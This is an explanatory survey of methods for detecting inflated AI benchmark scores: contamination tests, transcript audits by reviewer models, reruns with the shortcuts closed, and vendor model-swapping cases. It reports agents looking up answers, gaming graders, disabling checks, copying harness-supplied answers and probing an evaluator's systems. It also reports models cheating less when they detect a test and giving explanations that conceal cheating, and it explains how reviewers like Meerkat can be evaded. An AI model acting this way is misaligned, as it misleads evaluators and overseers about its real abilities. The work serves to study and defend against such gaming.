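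The team checked that the two sets were similar. People picked out the one new problem among five 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two models trained on data from before 2021, when GSM8K appeared, did about equally well on both sets, but this is weaker evidence because models of that age could solve very few such problems.

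The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. For a model that scores around 80%, a drop that large is about five standard errors. Models in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it had not just memorised answers.

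Mistral's largest model showed no drop. The researchers doubt that Mistral removed test questions from the training data of that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has seen the answers. A matched test therefore measures how much exposure to the questions raised a score, so a model trained on every question can still pass.

Evidence that a model has already seen a test's questions can't replace testing it on new ones. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) let Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base keep writing after it had answered a test question. It then reproduced other questions from the same tests, including 80% of GSM8K with the correct final answers. When the researchers marked all the reproduced questions wrong, its GSM8K score fell from 91% to 17%. But this assumes that the model could solve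 none of the problems it had memorised. Testing it on new problems would show how many it can solve without having memorised them.

### Generating new questions automatically

Writing competition problems by hand is expensive. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to turn each existing problem into a template, a program that fills in new values, and a program that calculates the answer. The answer program had to reproduce the known answer when given the original values. Converting all 1,319 GSM8K problems cost about $100, and AIME problems cost about $11 each. Experts checked 209 of the new competition problems and found no errors.

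The researchers tested 16 models on old and new versions of four tests:

| Test | Old problems (%) | New versions (%) | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.85 | 95.20 | +0.35 (−0.9 to +1.6) |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.34 | 57.30 | −1.04 (−3.0 to +0.9) |
| AIME 2025 | 79.21 | 72.13 | −7.08 (−9.8 to −4.3) |
| AIME 2024 | 84.46 | 70.25 | −14.21 (−17.0 to −11.4) |

All 16 models did worse on the new versions of both AIME tests, so none could serve as a trusted reference. Cheng and colleagues instead used Beyond-AIME as the control, a test that is at least as hard as AIME but used by far fewer people. Scores dropped 13.2 points more on AIME 2024 than on Beyond-AIME (9.9 to 16.4). The drop on AIME 2025, which had been public for less time, was half as large.

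This pattern is consistent with the models being familiar with the published problems, but the intervals make the evidence look stronger than it is. They account for variation among the 16 models but not among the problems, and each year of AIME has only 30 problems. If the average change had a standard deviation of 30 points across problems, the difference between the two years could easily be due to chance.

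New values can also make an elegant competition problem harder. In one case, a model reused a feature of the original solution in a version where it no longer applied. The model may have remembered the solution, or the new version may have needed more thought. As a better check, Cheng and colleagues propose repeating the procedure with problems published after all the models were trained. If familiarity explains the drop in scores, the drop should disappear on those problems.

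The results also give some reason to look closely at individual models. MiniMax M2 lost 29 points on AIME 2024, about 16 more than the average of the other 15 models. It also had the largest drop on AIME 2025.

### Small changes to old questions

A tester can also change an old task slightly and see whether the system adapts. MaxxBench does this with 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's developers wrote its tasks from scratch to limit contamination. Some of MaxxBench's changes are as minor as requiring lowercase filenames. When Qin and colleagues tested systems on both versions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Without a trusted reference system, we can't tell how much of either drop occurred because the changes made the tasks harder. The drops differ by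 only 2.5 points, which is too little to single out Kimi on 89 tasks.

*RTL-BenchMT* (2026) compares models on tasks in writing code for electronic circuits. The researchers rewrote each task description in four ways. CodeV, a model fine-tuned for this kind of work, did 9.6% worse with the new wording, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek did only slightly worse. CodeV may have overfitted to the benchmark, or its narrow training may have made it more sensitive to wording in general.

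Since each altered task has an original partner, the tester can count how often the result changes. Chance produces changes in both directions, so the evidence lies in the imbalance. Suppose a system passes 40 tasks only in their original form and 20 only in their altered form. McNemar's test gives

z = (40 − 20)/√(40 + 20) ≈ 2.6

and a two-sided p-value of about 0.01. The 40 failures alone would have exaggerated the problem. This test shows that the system does worse on the altered tasks, but the tester still needs reference systems to learn whether other systems do too.

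Editing a task to contradict a memorised answer gives more specific evidence. Qin and colleagues cite an experiment by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule, which extra difficulty would not explain.

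Qin and colleagues repeated the search for hidden rules without the edited tasks. An automatic judge found possible cases in 9 of 63 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

### Splitting a test by date

Some benchmarks keep adding questions, so a tester can compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data ends. LiveCodeBench allows this for programming because it groups problems into time-stamped windows, as Ganhotra notes. A sharp drop in score at the cutoff date suggests that seeing the older problems in training helped the model.

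Comparing models with different cutoff dates helps separate exposure from difficulty. If the problems published in one month were unusually hard, every model should do worse on them. If exposure is the cause, each model's score should drop on problems published after its own cutoff.

*mmJEE-Eval* (2025), a benchmark based on an Indian engineering entrance exam, shows how uncertain a date split can be. GPT-5 scored 5.3 points lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2019–2024 exams, o3 scored 4.7 lower and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.3 lower. Open models scored 0.2 to 1.9 points higher. Relative to the open models, GPT-5 dropped 5.5 to 7.2 points.

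But there were only 190 new questions, so a score near 80% has a standard error of 2.9 points on the new set alone. The open models also scored 28 to 37 points below the leading ones, so they make poor references.

Matched, altered and date-split tests usually keep the old test's format and style, so a model trained on the test task may do well on all of them, just as it would on both halves of a Kaggle test. To detect this kind of tuning, an outsider needs tests that vendors had less reason to prepare for.

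### Comparing benchmarks that labs do and don't report

CAISI made a small comparison of this kind when it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged further behind Opus 4.6 on private tests than on a public one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for a similar pattern across many models. Their work, a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts models and benchmarks on a single scale using this equation:

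score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, so a model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The best models gained about 0.55 units of ability per year.

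To look for gaming, the researchers took 19 benchmarks from 2024 or later. At least one of eight major labs had reported a score on 9 of them, and none had on the other 10. The researchers estimated each model's ability once from each group. The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so they put one benchmark, the anchor, in both groups to make the estimates comparable. They repeated the analysis with different anchors.

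Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the benchmarks that labs report. At 0.55 units per year, that is about two and a half months of progress. On a benchmark with α = 1, a 0.12-unit difference would raise a score from 50% to 53%.

The researchers used a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the difference:

1. Choose an anchor and divide the remaining benchmarks at random into two groups of equal size.
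2. Add the anchor to both groups, estimate every model's ability from each group, and record the average difference.
3. Repeat this 100 times, and find how often a random division gives a difference at least as large as the real one.

That share is the p-value. It averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 depending on the anchor, so the difference was not statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that labs are honest, partly because a test on 19 benchmarks has little statistical power. If a one-sided p-value of 0.22 is typical and the random differences are roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 0.16 units. A difference would then have to be about 0.26 units, or more than five months of progress, to be statistically significant.

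The equation also can't detect inflation that all models share. If every lab raised its score on a benchmark by the same amount of apparent ability, the benchmark's estimated difficulty would fall and the ability estimates would stay almost the same. An average across all models can also hide large inflation by a few labs.

The two groups are an imperfect guide to what labs tune for. One lab's published score puts a benchmark in the "reported" group for every lab, and a lab can tune to a benchmark without publishing its score. Even a significant difference could have an innocent cause. For example, Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test of recognising places from images, possibly because Anthropic concentrates on coding.

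*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes a related check for whether scores on one benchmark rise relative to scores on another after the first benchmark's release. The release date helps because a lab can hardly tune to a test that does not exist yet.

### When the new test is harder or broken

The more a new test differs from the old one, the harder it is to blame a lower score on gaming. When SWE-bench Pro appeared, the best models were solving more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified but only about 23% of Pro's public tasks. Pro's designers had deliberately chosen longer and more difficult tasks, so this gap does not measure gaming. The best model scored 41.2% on *SWE-Bench ProMax*, another deliberately hard benchmark, whose tasks change an average of 11.4 files each.

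Pro also had broken tasks, about 30% of the 731 public ones by OpenAI's estimate. OpenAI first used an automated filter to flag 286 suspicious tasks. After AI agents reviewed these, a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the 731). Software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). In one task, the instructions showed a line starting with one space, but the hidden tests required two. The reviewers didn't examine the tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so the true share could be higher.

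If 30% of the tasks were impossible, an agent that solves 75% of sound tasks would score about 53%, a drop of about 22 points due to broken tasks alone. No agent could then score above 70%. But the best score on Pro reached 80.3% within eight months, so agents must have passed some of the broken tasks. Some of these had tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution, which raises scores. Agents may also have guessed or remembered the missing details, or found the answers online during the run.

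Reference systems correct for defects only if the defects affect all systems equally. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) audited SWE-Milestone, a coding benchmark whose tests sometimes require a name or file path that the instructions never mention. Parts of the code with this problem failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without it. If a quarter of a new test had this defect and the old test had none, scores would drop by 8 points without any gaming. Removing the affected tests barely changed the ranking of systems, but the defects favoured agents that reproduced names from the original project. A contaminated agent could therefore lose fewer points than an uncontaminated reference system and appear to have no excess drop.

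New questions can also be too easy. Cheng and colleagues tried to make harder versions of problems from AMO-Bench, a mathematics test built from problems that strong models often failed, but the average score rose from 32% to 45%. The original problems were unusually hard, and the ones generated from them tended to be less so. A tester who used such a set could miss an inflated score.

Ding found almost no tests with unstated requirements in benchmarks whose developers had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests. Testers should therefore check their tasks for defects, and do so before running the suspect model, because seeing the scores makes it tempting to remove only the tasks that spoil the expected result.

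## What do an agent's logs show about how it passed?

An agent's transcripts often show how it passed a benchmark's questions. Testing it on new questions can reveal that its score was inflated, but not how it passed the old ones. An agent can cheat during the test itself, so cheating is possible even on a benchmark that no model has trained on.

### Three ways to pass without doing the work

An agent may find the answer instead of working it out. On SWE-bench, for example, an agent with internet access can look up the published repair, and one without it may find the repair in project files that the benchmark's designers forgot to remove. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, call this solution contamination. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which agents with search tools found the answers to about 3% of benchmark questions online.

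An agent may also pass by exploiting a faulty grader, which Hamin and Edelman call grader gaming. In one SWE-bench Verified task, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an internal check in the program fail. CAISI found that the model disabled the check instead. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, agents have to attack a server through one specific vulnerability. The grader checked only the effect on the server, so several models passed some tasks by overloading the server instead.

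The vendor's harness may supply the answer to a task. The agent may not be breaking any rule in that case, since it only follows the notes it received. Re-running the same harness would give the same score, so an outsider has to examine what the harness gave the agent or test the agent on new tasks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* uses the word "cheating" without implying that a model meant to deceive. Some models described their actions as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

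### Reviewing transcripts with a second model

Large evaluations produce more text than people can read. Kouremetis and colleagues, at the company Dreadnode, collected 1,518 transcripts with an average of about 111 messages each. Evaluators therefore have a second model review the transcripts and ask people to check what it finds. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a typical system:

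1. Give the reviewing model the transcript, the task's result, its intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. Include examples of what to flag and what to ignore.
2. Have three different models review each transcript. Each gives its confidence, from 1 to 10, in any cheating it finds and lists the relevant messages.
3. Average the three confidence scores, and flag the transcript if the average is at least 5.

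People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says the reviewers had been flagging legitimate solutions as cheating, and became much more reliable once they had the intended solution. It recommends starting with over-sensitive reviewers, since people can discard false alarms but may never see a case the reviewers missed.

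Kouremetis and colleagues found that their reviewing model missed cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added a program that searched every transcript for warning signs, such as a web search for the competition a task came from. When the program flagged something the model had not, the model reviewed the transcript again, and a person settled any remaining disagreement. The reviewing model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the 22 models under test and had the second-lowest overall rate of attempted cheating. The other checks make bias in its own favour less likely but don't rule it out.

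Reviewers need a record of what the agent did as well as its explanations, because asking it whether it cheated is unreliable. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to attempts to cheat and described them as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning also often left out the cheating, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question.

### Finding answers that the harness supplied

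Reviewers who read one transcript at a time can miss evidence that is spread across several. Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, developed a method called Meerkat that compares transcripts with one another:

1. Convert each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its content, and use the numbers to sort similar transcripts into groups and subgroups.
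2. Give an AI agent the transcripts, the groups and a plain-language description of the violation to look for.
3. Have the agent investigate the most suspicious groups. It scores each transcript for how likely it is to be part of a violation, and lists any transcripts that together provide the evidence.

In tests with known answers, Meerkat was only slightly better than ordinary reviewers at finding agents that had cheated on coding tasks. Its advantage was larger when no single transcript contained enough evidence.

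Stein and colleagues used Meerkat on 364 transcripts from the entry that led the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard in March 2026. The entry used a harness called ForgeCode and had a pass rate of 81.8%. The harness had given the agent files of notes, and on two tasks these clearly contained the exact answer the grader expected. One note included an earlier run's score of zero and the answer that run should have given. The agent copied the answer and checked its work against the same note.

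To estimate the effect of the notes, the researchers replaced the result of every run that mentioned them with that of the next-best entry using the same model. ForgeCode's pass rate fell to 71.7%, which would have put it in 14th place. This figure was calculated from existing results rather than measured by rerunning the agent without the notes. It may overstate the inflation, because some of the notes may have contained only legitimate advice and ForgeCode may be a better harness in other ways. It may also understate the inflation if the agent sometimes used the notes without mentioning them.

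Stein and colleagues call this cheating by the developer. The transcripts are strong evidence that the harness supplied answers, but weaker evidence that anyone meant it to, because software that automatically saved lessons from failed runs could have written the same note.

The researchers saw only the parts of the files that appeared in the transcripts. A vendor could hide such help by keeping it out of the logs it submits. Disguising transcripts can also defeat Meerkat. In a separate test on coordinated misuse, the researchers used their knowledge of how Meerkat groups transcripts to scatter those from the misuse among unrelated groups. Meerkat's average precision, which measures how well it ranks misuse transcripts above harmless ones, fell from 0.10 to 0.01.

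### Why audits report such different rates

CAISI searched its old logs from three benchmarks and found successful cheating in 0.1% to 4.8% of runs, with the highest rate on CVE-Bench. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which agents look for a hidden string called a flag, the rate was 0.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, agents looked up the repair in 0.1% of runs and gamed the grader in 0.2%. These rates are lower bounds, because the reviewers may have missed some cases. They also combine models that cheated at different rates. One model, o4-mini, did all the grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified, where it cheated on 5 of 498 tasks, or 1%.

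Two other audits used Cybench. Stein and colleagues found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%). Kouremetis and colleagues ran 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks. When the prompt didn't forbid cheating, they found it in 78 of 210 successful runs (37.1%).

AISI tested five models on its own hacking tasks, with 475 runs per model. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports attempted cheating in 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview and up to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats these results as lower bounds. It says it reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a capability score, and that it knows of no successful cheating in its published results.

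| Audit | What counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, three benchmarks | Success due to cheating | All runs | 0.1–4.8% |
| Stein and colleagues, Cybench | Success with cheating | 464 successful runs | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, Cybench | Success with any sign of cheating | 210 successful runs | 37.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, Cybench | Any attempt | 506 runs | 33.0% |
| AISI, its own tasks | Any attempt | 475 runs per model | 7.8–14.1% |

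The rates vary partly because they are shares of different totals. Kouremetis and colleagues found 78 cheated passes, which are 37.1% of the successful runs but only 15.4% of all runs. Even the lower figure is about 50 times CAISI's rate on the same benchmark.

The agents also had different opportunities to cheat. Kouremetis and colleagues gave every agent a web search tool, and 96% of the cheating they found involved the web. CAISI's agents used older models and had to reach the internet through general programming tools. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other audits may have found less cheating because their prompts discouraged it. This can't explain CAISI's rate on Cybench, because CAISI had not told those models that looking up the answers was forbidden.

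The definitions also differ. CAISI counted a run only if cheating led to the solution, while Kouremetis and colleagues counted any pass in which the agent had searched for the puzzle or its competition by name, even if the search didn't find an answer.

Some of those agents could probably have solved the puzzle without cheating. When Kouremetis and colleagues added a strict warning against cheating, cheated passes fell from 78 to 11 and clean passes rose from 132 to 174. Without the warning, the average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% counting only clean passes. With the warning, the clean pass rate was 34.4%. The researchers attribute the whole 15-point gap between 41.5% and 26.1% to cheating, but the gap between 41.5% and 34.4% suggests that cheating inflated the average score by about 7 points. The inflation could be larger if the warning led some models to cheat in ways that the reviewers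 missed.

The researchers also say that cheating inflated Claude Opus 4.8's score by a factor of 2.4, because only 8 of its 19 passes were clean. But the model had 20 clean passes with a milder warning and 14 with the strict one. Each model tried each task only once per prompt, and the researchers estimate that chance alone could change a model's total by about four tasks.

Other research confirms that the set-up can greatly affect how often agents cheat. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Earlier work by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found cheating in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and over 30% on research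 engineering tasks, according to Kouremetis and colleagues. A cheating rate from one audit therefore can't be used to correct a vendor's score on a different test.

### Correcting for the reviewer's mistakes

A reviewing model's sensitivity is the share of cheated runs that it flags. Its specificity is the share of honest runs that it clears. The runs it flags are a mixture of real cheating and false alarms:

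flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 30% of runs. The true rate of cheating is (0.30 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.25/0.80, or about 31%. In 1,000 runs, agents would have cheated in about 313. The reviewer would catch 266 of these, miss 47 and wrongly flag 34 honest runs. The misses and false flags nearly cancel out, so the flagged rate is close to the true rate.

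The reviewer's errors don't cancel out when cheating is rare. If the same reviewer flagged 5% of runs, the formula would give a true rate of zero, because the reviewer would flag that many even if every agent were honest. People can solve this problem by checking the flagged runs and removing all the false alarms. The specificity is then 1, and the true rate is the flagged rate divided by the sensitivity. CAISI's flagged rate of 4.8% on CVE-Bench would then give a true rate of 5.6% with a sensitivity of 0.85, or 9.6% with a sensitivity of 0.5.

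The corrected rate has a standard error of approximately

SE = √(f(1 − f)/n + t² · s(1 − s)/a + (1 − t)² · c(1 − c)/b)/(s + c − 1)

Here *f* is the flagged rate among *n* runs, *t* is the corrected rate, *s* is the sensitivity measured on *a* cheated runs, and *c* is the specificity measured on *b* honest runs. With 500 runs in the audit, 100 runs known to be cheated and 100 known to be honest, the standard error in the example is 3.5 points, and the 95% interval is about 24% to 38%. An evaluator who treated the sensitivity and specificity as exact would get a standard error of 2.6 points.

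To measure sensitivity properly, people have to read a random sample of the transcripts that the reviewer cleared, as well as those it flagged. AISI tested its reviewer on cheating that people had already found, which may be unusually easy to spot and, if so, would make the measured sensitivity too high. CAISI, AISI, and Kouremetis and colleagues don't publish both figures for their reviewers, so readers can't apply the correction to their results.

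ImpossibleBench, a test that Kouremetis and colleagues describe, mostly removes the need for a reviewer. Its designers altered coding tasks so that no honest solution could pass, so any agent that passes must have cheated. Stricter instructions reduced cheating from over 85% to as little as 1%. But agents may cheat more often on impossible tasks than on ordinary ones. AISI once set an impossible task by accident, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. The model didn't get in, but the attempt triggered a security alert.

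### Running the test again with the shortcuts closed

A reviewer can tell from the logs that an agent looked up the answer, but not whether it could have passed without doing so. An evaluator can check by removing the shortcut and running the test again. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports such an experiment by Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool. Cursor deleted each project's history before the agent started and blocked internet access except to sites that supply software packages.

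On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. With 731 tasks, a 14-point drop is far too large to be luck. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

A reviewing model judged that Opus 4.8 retrieved the known repair in 63% of its successful runs. Counting all of those runs as failures would reduce its score from 87.1% to about 32%. With the shortcuts closed, however, it scored 73.0%, so it could solve most of the tasks without looking up the repair. Some of the 73% may still come from repairs that the model memorised in training, which no restriction on the harness can prevent. The score is also slightly above the 70% ceiling implied by OpenAI's estimate of broken tasks, which is another reason to doubt it.

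Closing the shortcuts also changed the comparison between models. These are the results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test:

| Model | Standard harness (%) | Shortcuts closed (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.13 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.55 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.40 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.27 |

Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank from 14.8 points to 6.0, so more than half of the apparent progress between versions disappeared. Composer 2.5 fell from second place in this group to last.

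Losing internet access could also lower the score of an agent that needed it only to read documentation. The tiny drop for Opus 4.6, the reference system here, suggests that the restrictions did not make the tasks much harder, though newer agents may make more use of legitimate online help. CAISI found that its agents used the internet mostly to install packages, which Cursor still allowed. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline but lets agents in cybersecurity tests install packages and visit approved sites.

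Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. Its model competes with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and Jain's post recommends private benchmarks such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But Cursor also reported that its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, which is unlikely to help its sales.

The size of the drops also depends on Cursor's setup. Cursor used old copies of the test environments, made before SWE-bench's maintainers removed the project history that contained the repairs. Agents also tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. It would therefore be a mistake to subtract 14 points from another company's score for Opus 4.8.

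### How should a cheated run count?

An evaluator who can't repeat the test has to decide what to do with the cheated runs. Suppose an agent has 60 clean passes, 20 cheated passes and 20 failures. Its score is 60% if cheated passes count as failures, 75% if the evaluator discards them and 80% if they count as successes.

The choice made a very large difference when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with its standard harness.

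| Treatment of cheated runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheated runs as failures. This gives an agent no credit for work it didn't do, but it underestimates the agent's ability if the agent could have succeeded without cheating, as Opus 4.8 often could in Cursor's experiment. Discarding the runs would be reasonable if cheating were equally common on all kinds of task, but in METR's data, discarding them left several of the most informative long tasks with no results. Counting the runs as successes gives the agent credit for exploiting a flaw as if it had completed the work.

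METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and the general trend in AI progress. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Testing the benchmark with an agent that does nothing

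The simplest way to check a benchmark for some faults, before running any real agent on it, is to run an agent that does nothing or gives the same useless answer to every task. This agent should score zero, so every task it passes has a faulty grader or needs no work. If it passes 40 of 500 tasks, 8 percentage points of any other agent's score could come from tasks that require no ability. The evaluator should repair or remove those tasks before comparing systems.

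Testing a benchmark with a "null model", which ignores the question, can expose serious problems. Kouremetis and colleagues cite an experiment in which a null model achieved a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to judge answers. The experimenters had designed the null model's fixed response to exploit the judge's instructions, and a blank answer would not have exposed the fault.

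BenchJack looks for faults that need more effort to exploit. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, it audited ten prominent agent benchmarks and found that most would give a near-perfect score to an agent that hadn't solved any tasks. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, separately built an agent that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified by interfering with how the tests reported results.

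These experiments show that a vendor's agent could have cheated, but an outsider needs the transcripts to find out whether it used the fault. Repairing the benchmark wouldn't remove answers that the harness supplied.

### Do the newest models cheat less?

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published results suggesting that some of the newest models cheat far less than their rivals. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of 20 models that measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic models, but Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon also had a low rate, at 8.0%.

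GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is an average over 25 scenarios, so it could mean that the model cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others. Gray Swan's definition also covers more than cheated passes. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. A buyer therefore can't use these rates to work out how much of a vendor's benchmark score came from cheating.

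Models may also behave better when they detect a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment on a task designed to tempt agents to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and the author calls the results tentative, but they are a reason to doubt that low cheating rates in tests will carry over to real use. METR had warned in June that if later models showed far fewer faults, the models might have learned to evade detection.

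Cheating rates also differ between tests. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on Gray Swan's findings, gives a rate of 4.1% for both Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5. On a benchmark that peralice was helping to develop, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. When peralice first skimmed the Fable 5.2 runs that the automatic grader had flagged, the model's explanations seemed so honest that the flags looked like false alarms. A closer reading showed that the numbers in the explanations didn't match those in the model's code, and that the grader had been right.

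## Is the system on sale the one that was tested?

Hardware manufacturers have deliberately programmed products to behave differently when they detect a benchmark, much as some models cheat less when a prompt mentions one. In 2001, reviewers found that ATI's graphics driver ran Quake III, a game widely used as a speed test, more slowly when they changed "Quake" to "Quack" in a copy of the game. In 2013, Ars Technica found that Samsung's Galaxy Note 3 phone sped up its processor for certain benchmark apps, raising scores by up to about 20%. The advantage disappeared when testers renamed an app.

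An AI vendor doesn't need to detect a test if it can submit one model and sell another.

### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score that ranked second on Chatbot Arena but belonged to a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". The company had also tested up to 27 variants privately, but the score would have described the wrong model even if Meta had tested only one.

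LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and published more than 2,000 of the match-ups. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons and fell from second to fifth place when LMArena adjusted for style.

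The Arena then tested the released version, which ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model*. A user's post quoted in TechEDT's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place. If that rank is right, the style adjustment explains only a small part of the fall, and voters must have liked other things about the experimental version too.

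In Meta's partial defence, the Arena didn't specifically forbid customised models, and Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental" (heise online, *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*). But readers couldn't tell from the label that the result didn't apply to the model they could download.

Evidence about intent came later from Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist. He told the Financial Times that the team had improved its scores by choosing a different model for each benchmark, and that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. This is a serious statement from a senior insider, but probably not a first-hand account. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that LeCun had previously reported almost no involvement in Meta's language models since the first Llama. He was also leaving to start a company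 based on a rival approach.

### Reflection 70B

In September 2024, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer announced Reflection 70B as the best open model in the world. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran the released weights and found that they did worse than Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which Shumer said was Reflection's base model. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave the company access to a hosted version, which did better, but not as well as the announcement had claimed.

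Users then compared the hosted version with the downloaded weights. With some prompts, the hosted version identified itself as Anthropic's Claude, and the word "Claude" was missing from answers that should have contained it. The self-identification is weak evidence, because a model trained on another model's answers may give the wrong name. A system prompt (hidden instructions from the provider) can also change the name a model gives. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* by telling three other models that they were Llama. The missing word is harder to explain without a filter. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, later denied that the service had ever used Claude and said a bug had affected some of the published scores. Whichever model was hosted, its results did not show how well the downloaded weights performed.

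### Testing whether two sets of answers come from one model

A statistical test can make this comparison without relying on a model's answers about its identity. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the paid service and from a trusted reference, such as the published weights running on the tester's own computer. The null hypothesis is that both sets come from the same distribution. A single pair of answers is not enough, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Cai and colleagues never got exact matches between commercial services and their own copies of two models, even with randomness turned off.

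The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart the two distributions are. Its square is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two reference answers to a prompt, y and y′ are two answers from the service, and E is the average over such pairs. The function k, called a kernel, measures how similar two answers are. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a simple kernel that counts the positions where two answers have the same token or character.

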